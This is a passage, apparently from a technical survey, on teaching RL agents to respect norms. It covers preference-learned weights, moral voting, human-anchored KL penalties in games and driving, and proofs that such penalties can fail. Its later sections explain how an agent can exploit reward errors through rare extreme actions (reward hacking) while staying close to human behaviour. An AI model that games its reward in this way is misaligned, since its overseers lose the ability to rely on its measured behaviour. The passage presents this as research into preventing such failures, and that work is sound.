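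$$\lambda\,\big[f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,R(s,a)$$

He points out that this amounts to maximizing task reward under a KL penalty for departing from the behaviour that the learned reward predicts.

The test environment was a burning warehouse on a grid. The task reward favoured time spent on one square, where the robot could fight the fire or call for help. Lost workers wandered the warehouse, and the robot could save them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps. The norm reward came from only ten demonstrations, in which the demonstrator mostly went after the workers and ignored the task. This made the norm easy to isolate, but demonstrators outside an experiment rarely ignore the task this way.

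With a weight of 0.1, the agent saved workers and spent time on its square. Peschl found this weight by training a separate agent for each of several values. That is manageable with one norm, but each additional norm multiplies the number of weight combinations.

### Learning the weight from people's choices

*MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl et al., 2022) replaces this search with questions to a person. It first runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separately on each expert's demonstrations, which gives one norm reward per expert. The task reward can be added as another component. It then looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that combine these rewards.

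*MORAL* keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, which starts out uniform. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains for a while on the combined reward, using the average weights under the current distribution.
2. A person sees two recorded episodes of the agent's behaviour and says which is better.
3. The method updates the distribution, so that weights which predicted the answer become more probable.

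The update assumes that people usually, though not always, prefer the episode with the higher combined reward. If $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ lists the total of each reward over an episode $\tau$, then

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_1)} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(\tau_2)}}$$

Suppose the weight on violations is equally likely to be 1 or 5 in the earlier example, where one delivery route earns 10 with a violation and the other earns 7 without one. At the average weight of 3, both routes are worth 7, so the robot has no preference. A person then says that the route without a violation is better. If the weight is 1, the routes are worth 9 and 7, and the person had a 12% chance of giving this answer. If the weight is 5, they are worth 5 and 7, and the chance was 88%. The answer therefore raises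 the probability that the weight is 5 from 50% to 88%. The average weight rises to about 4.5, and the robot takes the route without a violation. A second such answer would raise the probability to 98%.

To save the person's time, the method selects pairs of episodes for them to compare where either answer would rule out many weights. The pairs come from the agent's recent behaviour, so they cannot include a kind of behaviour that the agent never tries.

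### What the tests of MORAL found

The first test, *Emergency*, is similar to the burning warehouse. An agent and six lost people start at random positions on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent has 75 steps and earns 0.1 points for each one it spends at a fire extinguisher. The norm reward came from 50 demonstrations by a program that saved as many people as it could. Another program answered the questions by choosing the episode with more people saved, using time at the extinguisher to break ties.

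For comparison, the researchers used deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, an older method that trains one reward network from pairwise choices alone.

| | People saved (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher | Questions | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MORAL* | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 | 6 million |
| Pairwise choices alone | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 | 12 million |

Both methods saved nearly everyone, but *MORAL* spent more than three times as long at the extinguisher with a fortieth as many questions. After ten questions it already saved everyone consistently, though it spent less time on the task. The older method had to learn everything from the answers, while *MORAL* also had the task reward and the demonstrations. The older method was given 1,000 questions to compensate, but the comparison mostly shows how much that extra information helps.

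The program's answers in this test rank people strictly above the fire. Ethical embedding would aim for the same outcome by computing a sufficient weight. In this test, 25 answers were enough to find such a weight without listing any policies, but the method does not guarantee finding one.

In the second test, *Delivery*, the experts disagree. On a 16-by-16 grid, the agent has 50 steps to deliver packages to 12 places. It can also help people and clean dirty tiles, and it breaks a vase whenever it steps on one. One set of demonstrations came from a program that helped people, and the other from a program that cleaned. Both programs avoided the vases. The researchers tried many target ratios between delivering, helping and cleaning, and for each ratio a program answered 25 questions according to it.

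Most of the resulting agents matched their target ratio closely. The number of broken vases rose with the weight on delivery, since the delivery reward ignores vases. At some ratios the agent delivered a reasonable number of packages without breaking any vases. None of the questions were about vases, so it must have learned to avoid them from the demonstrations.

The researchers also tried to corrupt the agent by leaving out the delivery reward and answering every question in favour of the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The weights cannot be negative, so no mixture of two rewards that both discourage breaking vases can encourage it. This protection covers only norms on which all the experts agree. It also seems weaker when the mixture includes the task reward, because a malicious person could then put more weight on delivery and less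 on protecting the vases.

Random answers did more damage. When one answer in ten was random, the agents' behaviour moved sharply away from the target ratios, and adding more random answers had a smaller further effect. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with no wrong answers.

In these tests, programs, not people, supplied the demonstrations and the answers, and the answers followed a fixed rule that a weighted sum could largely reproduce. People might change their minds between questions or care about something that none of the rewards measures. No weights would then fit their answers, and the method would return the closest fit without warning.

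The learned norm rewards are another weakness. The researchers found that an agent trained from scratch on a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the original agent trained alongside that reward. They suspect that the reward is reliable mainly in the situations that the original agent visited. But a norm reward has to guide an agent with a different task, which will often encounter other situations.

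### Copying people's own compromises

People who do a job while respecting norms have already made the trade-off, so a designer could try to read the weight from their behaviour. This works most directly when the task reward is known. Suppose a lawn lies between a car park and an office, and walking round it takes three minutes longer than crossing it. Of 100 recorded people, 73 walk round and 27 cross. (The numbers are invented.) Under the model of choice that Scobee and Sastry used, where the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward, the odds of walking round are

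$$\frac{73}{27} \approx 2.7 \approx e^{\,w-3}$$

This gives a weight of about 4, so people treat crossing the lawn as if it added four minutes to their trip. If nobody had crossed, we could infer from the records only that the weight was well above 3.

A penalty inferred in this way is already in units of task reward, so it needs no separate weight. But it reflects what was at stake for the demonstrators, so a penalty inferred from office workers may not apply to an ambulance crew that would save the same three minutes by crossing the lawn. An agent that always maximizes reward would also walk round the lawn every time, because the penalty of four exceeds the gain of three, and would not reproduce the mixture of behavior that people show.

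Glazier and colleagues tried to copy the process by which people reach a compromise, using multi-alternative decision field theory. In its standard form, this psychological model updates a list of preferences $P$, one for each action, at every moment of deliberation:

$$P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + C\,M\,W(t)$$

The matrix $M$ holds each policy's evaluation of each action, and $W(t)$ selects the policy the agent attends to at time $t$. $C$ compares each action with the average of the others. $S$ makes earlier preferences fade and lets similar actions weaken each other. When deliberation ends, the agent takes the action with the highest preference.

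The model still has a trade-off weight, which is the probability that attention goes to the norm policy. If deliberation is long and $S$ has no effect, the random shifts in attention average out and the agent picks the action with the best weighted average. The model can differ from an ordinary weighted sum because deliberation is short and actions interact, so it could reproduce compromises that no weight in such a sum can select.

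To fit this model to people, a researcher would have to record their choices in situations where the task and the norms conflict, and then find the attention probability, deliberation length and matrix $S$ that best predict those choices. Glazier and colleagues did not do this. Their simulated demonstrator would accept a detour of up to about 12 steps to avoid one violation only because the researchers had set the penalties at 4 points per step and 50 per violation.

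### Scale, and voting as an alternative

As the Pac-Man experiment showed, a trade-off weight is right for only one scale of the rewards it combines. If a designer switches from measuring a car's progress in kilometres to metres, the task reward grows a thousandfold, so the weight on norms must grow a thousandfold to keep the same balance.

A computed weight adapts to the change if the designer reruns the algorithm. A weight learned from choices also adapts, but the scale of the rewards can distort the learning. If the rewards in the two-route example were ten times as large, a single answer would make one weight about 500 million times as probable as the other, and a mistaken answer could be nearly impossible to undo. *MORAL* therefore divides each learned reward by the average total that the corresponding imitating agent earns.

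Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, looked for a method that scale cannot affect. Their agent gives each of several moral theories a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. They compare utilitarianism, which counts every harm, with deontology, which in their simplified version counts only harms that the agent causes. Since nobody knows how to put the two on a common scale, the agent chooses actions by a vote among the theories. Under their principle of "proportional say", a theory's influence depends on its credence, not the size of its numbers.

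In the version called Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and gets a fixed budget of votes per episode. At every step, each agent spends some of its budget for or against each action. Each agent's votes are weighted by the credence in its theory, and the action with the highest total wins.

They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing and let it hit $X$ people:

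| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is a reasonable compromise when $X$ is large, but Nash voting almost never selected it. Each theory's agent spent its whole budget on its favourite action, and the theory with the higher credence determined the outcome. In a simpler version with two options, the number of people at risk also made no difference. It did matter when each episode contained two such decisions, because the agents then had a reason to save votes for the more important one.

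Their second method, variance voting, prevents this tactical spending by calculating the votes directly. It takes each theory's Q-values, subtracts their mean $\mu_i(s)$ in the current state, and divides by $\sigma_i$, a measure of how much the theory's Q-values typically differ between actions. The agent then takes the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

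where $C_i$ is the credence of theory $i$. Multiplying a theory's rewards by a thousand also multiplies its $\sigma_i$ by a thousand, so the vote stays the same. In the table above with $X = 5$, both theories' scores have the same spread, so with equal credence the sums decide: −5 for pushing, −3 for switching and −5 for doing nothing. The agent switches.

Once the $\sigma_i$ settle, this is a weighted sum with weights $C_i/\sigma_i$, so variance voting chooses the trade-off weights automatically. It also avoids the egocentric planning of the Pac-Man orchestrator, because each $Q_i$ estimates value under the joint policy, as Russell and Zimdars recommended.

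The rule has its own flaw, because adding an option that neither theory would choose can change the decision between the others. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" option, scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, to the simple trolley problem. The added option raises utilitarianism's $\sigma$ far more than deontology's. With five people on the track, and counting only this one decision, the credence in utilitarianism needed for the agent to pull the switch rises from 50% to about 89%.

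This would matter if a designer combined the task and norm rewards by voting. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that their methods may help balance other kinds of reward, but they tested only moral theories. Suppose the norm reward for a car penalizes both cutting in line and hitting a pedestrian. The huge penalty for hitting a pedestrian would inflate the norm's $\sigma$ and weaken its vote on cutting in line, even though hitting someone is never a realistic choice for the car. Conversely, a norm that seldom matters would have a small $\sigma$, which would magnify even trivial preferences.

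Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system has to give up at least one of three properties:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the system does not choose the worse one.
- Adding an option that does not win leaves the choice between the others unchanged.
- No single voter always decides.

Variance voting does not satisfy the second property, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does not satisfy the first. Ethical embedding violates the third because it always puts the norm first and uses the task reward only to choose among options that score equally on the norm.

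Voting also requires the designer to choose a number, because credences replace the weight. Credences are easier to interpret than raw weights, though. Ecoffet and Lehman made them adjustable after training by giving them to the networks as an input and training the networks on many different values.

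## What happens when a reward-seeking agent is held close to a copy of human behaviour?

A designer can also use human behaviour without turning it into a norm reward. They train a policy by behavioural cloning, freeze it as the anchor policy, and penalize the reward-seeking agent for departing from it. This method needs no list of norms or orchestrator, but it still needs a weight to balance the penalty against the reward.

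### The objective and its solution

Let $\tau$ be the anchor policy and $\lambda$ the trade-off weight. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes expected task reward minus a weighted KL divergence from the anchor:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

With a weight of zero on the KL penalty, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large weight the agent copies the anchor. The KL divergence is itself the penalty here, whereas in ethics shaping it only set the size of a bonus or penalty for particular actions.

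For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that add up to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ must therefore be the same for every action:

$$Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = \text{constant}$$

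Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The agent divides an action's value $Q$ by the weight, then multiplies the anchor's probability for that action by the exponential of the result. The same formula holds over many steps if $Q$ counts future penalties as well as future rewards.

In the earlier example of the racing car stuck behind a slower rival, nudging the rival was worth 31.94 and waiting 27.1. If human drivers nudge in one case out of 1,000, then with a weight of 1 the difference of 4.84 multiplies the odds of nudging by $e^{4.84}$, or about 126, and the agent nudges 11% of the time. With a weight of 5, it nudges about 0.26% of the time.

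### The order of the divergence

The formula above uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which measures the agent's divergence from the anchor. Some researchers use the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, which measures the anchor's divergence from the agent.

Suppose people wait with probability 0.999 and nudge with probability 0.001, while the agent waits with probability 0.9 and nudges with probability 0.1. The agent nudges 100 times as often as people do. The two divergences are

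$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{anchor}\,\|\,\text{agent}) = 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{0.9} + 0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{0.1} \approx 0.10$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{anchor}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.999} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.001} \approx 0.37$$

The anchor-relative order gives the term for nudging a weight of only 0.001, so it registers little more than the small drop in waiting.

The order also changes which policy is best. With the anchor-relative penalty, the derivative condition becomes $Q(a) + \lambda\,\tau(a)/\pi(a) = \mu$, so

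$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu - Q(a)}$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows how often the agent nudges in the racing example under each order.

| Trade-off weight | Agent relative to anchor | Anchor relative to agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 79% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.0% |

As the weight rises, the agent-relative penalty quickly suppresses the rare action, but the anchor-relative penalty does little until the weight is about as large as the reward at stake. If people never nudged at all, the agent-relative penalty would rule out nudging, while an anchor-relative penalty with a weight of 1 would still let the agent nudge 79% of the time. The contrast is less absolute in practice because a neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Even so, the agent-relative penalty is safer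 for the many norms that forbid things people almost never do.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes a penalty that doesn't use logarithms. It is based on the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a "virtue prior", a policy that represents good character. In the nudging example that difference is about 0.01, and it can never exceed 1, so a large enough task reward always outweighs it. The paper tests the method in a simplified game with one agent, where a larger penalty weight made the agent choose the honest action more often.

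### Origins in games with people

Researchers developed this kind of training for games where an agent must cooperate with people. An agent trained through self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself, may settle on conventions that no human shares.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the agent-relative penalty while their agent planned its moves in a version of Diplomacy without talking. In this board game, seven players compete for territory but need each other's support to gain it. With a weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as well as the cloned anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it beat planning without an anchor on both score and prediction. A mild pull towards human play did not reduce reward, probably because the other players in the test also played somewhat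 like humans. For chess and Go, the researchers used a standard tree search that implies the anchor-relative order, and they did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. The order matters most when rare forbidden moves offer a high reward, and chess and Go have no such moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, also used the same order during training. They ran 200 games with 62 people, placing one agent among six humans in each game. Among the 43 humans and agents who played at least five games, the two anchored agents ranked first and third. An agent that had learned from self-play without human data ranked 32nd. The error margins are too wide to show that the anchored agents beat the best humans. Three experts also judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and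 each chose an anchored agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The anchor mainly helped these agents predict what others would do, and it only loosely constrained their own moves. When predicting the other players, an agent assumed weights of up to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with a weight of 0.0001. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at that weight a move that scored only 0.001 higher could make up for being about 22,000 times rarer among people.

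Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, again with the agent-relative order. Their agent did better than human experts when each played with unfamiliar partners of varying skill. The researchers also argue that the anchor helps because an agent trained against a fixed model of a human partner tends to exploit the model's quirks, and staying near human play keeps the agent in situations where the model is reliable.

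### Thirty minutes of human driving

The score is the whole aim in Diplomacy, but a driver's task reward covers much less of what people expect on the road. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) gave simulated cars a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and no other reward. They deliberately left out rules about distance or right of way so that these would have to come from the anchor, a policy trained by behavioural cloning on 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty was anchor-relative, with a weight of 0.06.

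When every car in a scene followed the same policy, agents with and without the anchor reached their destinations about equally often. But when a single agent drove among recordings of human drivers in unfamiliar scenes, it collided in 27.3% of trials without the anchor and 14.7% with it. Anchored agents left the road slightly more often, in 9.3% of trials against 7.0%.

Those collision rates are far too high for a real car. The simulator was slow, and the agents had practised in only 200 scenes. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) removed these limits in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained agents for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one graphics card. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The team made anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes,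 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving, and again used the anchor-relative order.

The researchers then tested each agent in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes with recorded traffic. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it.

| | No anchor | Anchor from 30 minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
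| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Arrived with neither | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Average duration of a trip | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the share of trips that went entirely well barely changed because the anchored agent left the road more often. One cause may be that the anchor learned from recorded human actions that had been rounded to the nearest option available in the simulator. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own actions, this rounding raised the off-road rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had also seen the off-road rate rise with the anchor's weight, and attributed this to the agent imitating the anchor's poor actions.

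The collisions that remained were milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in the car's speed at impact, which predicts injuries well. Without an anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With an anchor, 2.0% did, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second (about 33 to 17 miles per hour).

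Much of the change in behaviour was in pace. Discounting makes an agent without an anchor rush and drive through narrow gaps. The anchored agent left more space, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. Its distance from the human driver's position, measured along the route, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, but it took about two thirds longer to arrive. The reward in this experiment barely penalised lost time, which would matter more to a taxi company.

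The anchor, a policy cloned from 30 minutes of data, finished only 37% of its trips without a collision or an off-road event. The agent trained near it finished 97%, so it had evidently learned to avoid many of the anchor's errors. More human data made little difference. The at-fault rate was 0.6% with 3 hours of data and 0.8% with 30 hours, a difference within the margin of error. By comparison, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

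Results were weaker in the 200 most difficult test scenes, those in which the most vehicles crossed the car's path. After practising in the largest set of scenes, the agent without an anchor caused collisions in 4.9% of trials, compared with 2.1% to 2.8% for agents with anchors learned from at least 30 minutes of data. The amount of practice affected the collision rate more than the anchor did. After practising in only 10 scenes, the agent caused collisions in 46.2% of trials without an anchor and 34.6% with one.

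The advantage also shrank when the other cars could react. In one test, a simple program that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead controlled the surrounding traffic. In that test's difficult scenes, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without an anchor and 2.8% with the 30-minute anchor, and both agents completed about 89% of trips cleanly.

No person drove alongside any of these agents. The recorded cars follow their old paths whatever the agent does, so they cannot brake for it, and some hit it from behind. The distance-keeping program does react, but not as a person would. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads. The Diplomacy tournament is stronger evidence of how such agents do with people, since people played against them, but it measured scores, not whether the agents followed norms.

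### A stronger anchor, and the task it carries

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses as its anchor a large model that was trained on the full set of Waymo driving recordings and takes the whole scene as input. The agent is a network about 50 times smaller than the best such model, and its input covers only what is within 50 metres. It is trained with two signals from the anchor, the agent-relative KL penalty and a reward of $\log \tau(a \mid s)$ for each action, which is higher the more probable the action is under the anchor.

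The two signals look alike but have different effects. Expanding the KL divergence shows why:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \tau(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \pi(a)]$$

The first term is the average of the likelihood reward. The second is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Without the entropy term, the agent does best by always taking the action humans take most often. If 60% of drivers go left round an obstacle and 40% go right, an agent trained on likelihood alone always goes left. With the KL penalty, it goes left 60% of the time.

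Chang and colleagues scored how closely simulated traffic matched recorded traffic, using the same kind of realism benchmark as Cornelisse and colleagues, where higher is better. Task reward alone gave 0.70. Adding the KL penalty to a goal reward gave 0.73, while adding the likelihood reward instead gave 0.69. Their best version scored 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best imitation model, but it ran about ten times as fast and collided less often.

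Anchor quality again mattered less than one might expect. An anchor with a realism score of only 0.64 still produced an agent that scored 0.73. Chang and colleagues describe the anchor as a soft guide rather than a target to copy.

They also found that agents with the KL penalty and penalties for collisions and leaving the road scored 0.74 without a reward for reaching a destination. The agents must therefore have learned much of the task, as well as the style of driving, from the KL penalty. This is convenient for simulating ordinary traffic, but it brings back the problem of separating the norm from the demonstrators' task. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest limiting the penalty to particular kinds of action, which would help if a designer knew which actions the norms concern.

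These realism scores are a poor measure of norms. Chang and colleagues show a case in which the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the agent got a lower score for driving straight on, even though it didn't touch the kerb. Agents also score higher when they repeat errors in the recordings, such as apparent collisions caused by sensor noise. Cornelisse and colleagues raise a separate doubt about the experiment. In its main version, pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings during training, so the anchor wasn't the agent's only source of human data.

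*SPACeR* does not settle which order of the divergence works better. It compares its agent with the older method of Cornelisse and Vinitsky, which scored 0.716, but the two methods also differ in the size of the anchor and its view of the scene.

### Can a small divergence hide a large harm?

These driving results concern common habits, such as keeping a distance. It is harder to tell whether staying close to human behaviour also prevents rare and serious harm. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's reward omits most of what matters in driving, and they say it is unclear whether the KL penalty can make up for the missing parts.

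Consider an action that people take once in a million cases. An agent that takes it in 1% of cases does so 10,000 times as often. Its agent-relative divergence from the anchor is only

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08$$

This is less than the divergence of the agent that nudged 10% of the time. A constraint on KL divergence limits how often an agent does unusual things, but not how bad those things are.

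In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when an agent held close to a copy of human behaviour can exploit errors in its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the agent's reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what the designer wants and $X$ is an error. Whether the agent can exploit the error depends on how rare extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

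Their first theorem states that if rewards under the anchor are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence from the anchor as small as you like. The proof moves a little probability onto extreme outcomes. Suppose that under the anchor, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. The agent raises that probability to $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward, whatever the value of $t$:

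| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the anchor | Probability under the agent | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence as the threshold $t$ rises. With a light tail, where the probability above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

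For norms, this means an agent could look almost human on average yet get its high reward from very rare, very strange actions that need not achieve anything the designer wants. Kwa and colleagues show that, in the limit, true utility can be no better than the anchor's. But they also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without bound.

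The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the details of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, uses the same agent-relative penalty, with the model as it was before this training as the anchor. They tested reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, and found that the rewards looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that earned extreme rewards. A policy that, 1% of the time, used the best text they found would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in reward. They warn that errors in future rewards may have heavier tails, and that the independence assumption behind their reassuring result probably fails in practice.

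A reward with an upper limit rules out the extreme version of the problem. The driving agents could earn at most 1 for a trip, so no strange action could bring a huge reward. The agent-relative order then gives a useful ceiling. If $B$ is the difference between the highest and the lowest Q-value in a state, the one-state solution implies

$$\pi(a) \le \tau(a)\,e^{B/\lambda}$$

With $B = 1$ and a weight of 0.5, the agent takes any action at most 7.4 times as often as the anchor would, so an action the anchor takes with probability one in a million has a probability below eight in a million for the agent. With a weight of 0.1, the factor is 22,000, which barely limits the agent. Under the anchor-relative order, the factor has no upper limit.

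### Measuring where the agent goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose using a different measure from the KL divergence and changing what is compared. They call the reward the agent receives a proxy for the true reward. In their definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy visits. Average speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. When the agent should also follow norms, the task reward is the proxy, and the true reward covers both the task and the norms.

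The usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues' first change is to compare occupancy measures, which record the share of (discounted) time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. A driver who turns into a pedestrian street at one junction and then drives normally departs from human behaviour in only one action, but spends the rest of the trip where human drivers never go, which the occupancy measure captures.

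Their second change is to use the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence penalizes making rare events more likely far more heavily than the KL divergence does. For the agent that turns a one-in-a-million event into a 1% event, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100.

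The choice follows from a guarantee. Express the proxy $Y$ and the true reward $X$ as standard deviations above their averages under the base policy, and let $r$ be their correlation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is uncorrelated with the true reward. The agent can raise the proxy through $X$, which is good, or through $Z$, which is hacking. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that the agent can raise the average of $Z$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

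$$\text{gain in } X \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{gain in } Y - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)$$

An agent that maximizes the right-hand side maximizes its guaranteed improvement. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1.25 standard deviations. If the divergence is 100, no gain is guaranteed. The formula also gives the trade-off weight, which in the proxy's own units is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the same weight.

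Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model. Comparing occupancy measures gave higher true reward than comparing action probabilities in every setting. In some settings they could hardly find a weight for the action-based penalty that prevented hacking and still let the agent improve on the base policy. The $\chi^2$ version was less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL and often achieved higher reward.

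Kwa and colleagues address part of this proposal, noting that KL has the same weakness with heavy tails when it compares occupancy measures, so changing what the penalty compares is not enough. The $\chi^2$ divergence does better on their construction. In the table of thresholds above, it is about 100 in both rows, so a higher threshold doesn't reduce the penalty for the same gain. This protection requires errors with a finite standard deviation, which the guarantee assumes. If the probability above $t$ fell only as fast as $1/t^{1.5}$, the penalty would again fall towards zero as $t$ grew.

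A designer cannot compute $r$ without some measurement of the true reward, which includes norms that nobody has written down. The agent's occupancy measure is also unknown, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator. This estimate is likely to be worst for events that the base policy almost never produces.

### When the anchor is only a guess

All these guarantees assume that the anchor's probabilities are accurate. But the anchor is a learned copy, and the data only partly determine its estimates for rare actions. Thirty minutes of driving at ten steps a second is 18,000 steps. If an action never occurs among them, people might still take it once in 6,000 steps or once in a billion, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The network's estimate then depends on how its training happened to turn out. If it assigns 1 in 1,000 to something people would never do,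 the agent-relative ceiling rises accordingly.

The copy differs most from real human behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a reward-seeking agent can bring those about. If an agent blocks a junction in a way no driver ever has, the copy has no relevant training examples. The penalty for departing from the copy may then be small, even for actions that any real driver would refuse.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues formalized this argument in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024). Their anchor is a Bayesian predictor, which weights many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves by the evidence for each. Using algorithmic information theory, they prove that a KL limit relative to such an anchor is not a reliable way to control a very capable agent. A careful predictor remains uncertain about what the person would do in new situations, which leaves the agent room to do things the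 person never would. They judged the systems of the time too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it, but they also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice.

The driving experiments could not have detected this problem because their agents had modest abilities, short trips and explicit penalties for the worst outcomes. A weak anchor worked well there because the task reward corrected its errors, but nothing corrects its errors on norms that the task reward leaves out.

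Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would avoid any action the trusted person might plausibly refuse to take, so it would be more cautious when the predictor is uncertain. At an unfamiliar junction, a self-driving car would then hold back where an ordinary anchored agent might proceed. This caution lowers task reward where data is sparse.

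## Can a norm model steer an agent that is already trained?

An anchor policy acts on an agent during training, so a designer who changes the norms has to retrain the agent. Policy shaping can avoid this by leaving the trained agent unchanged and using a norm model to adjust its action probabilities when it chooses an action. A norm model is any model that scores how acceptable an action is.

### Averaging and multiplying

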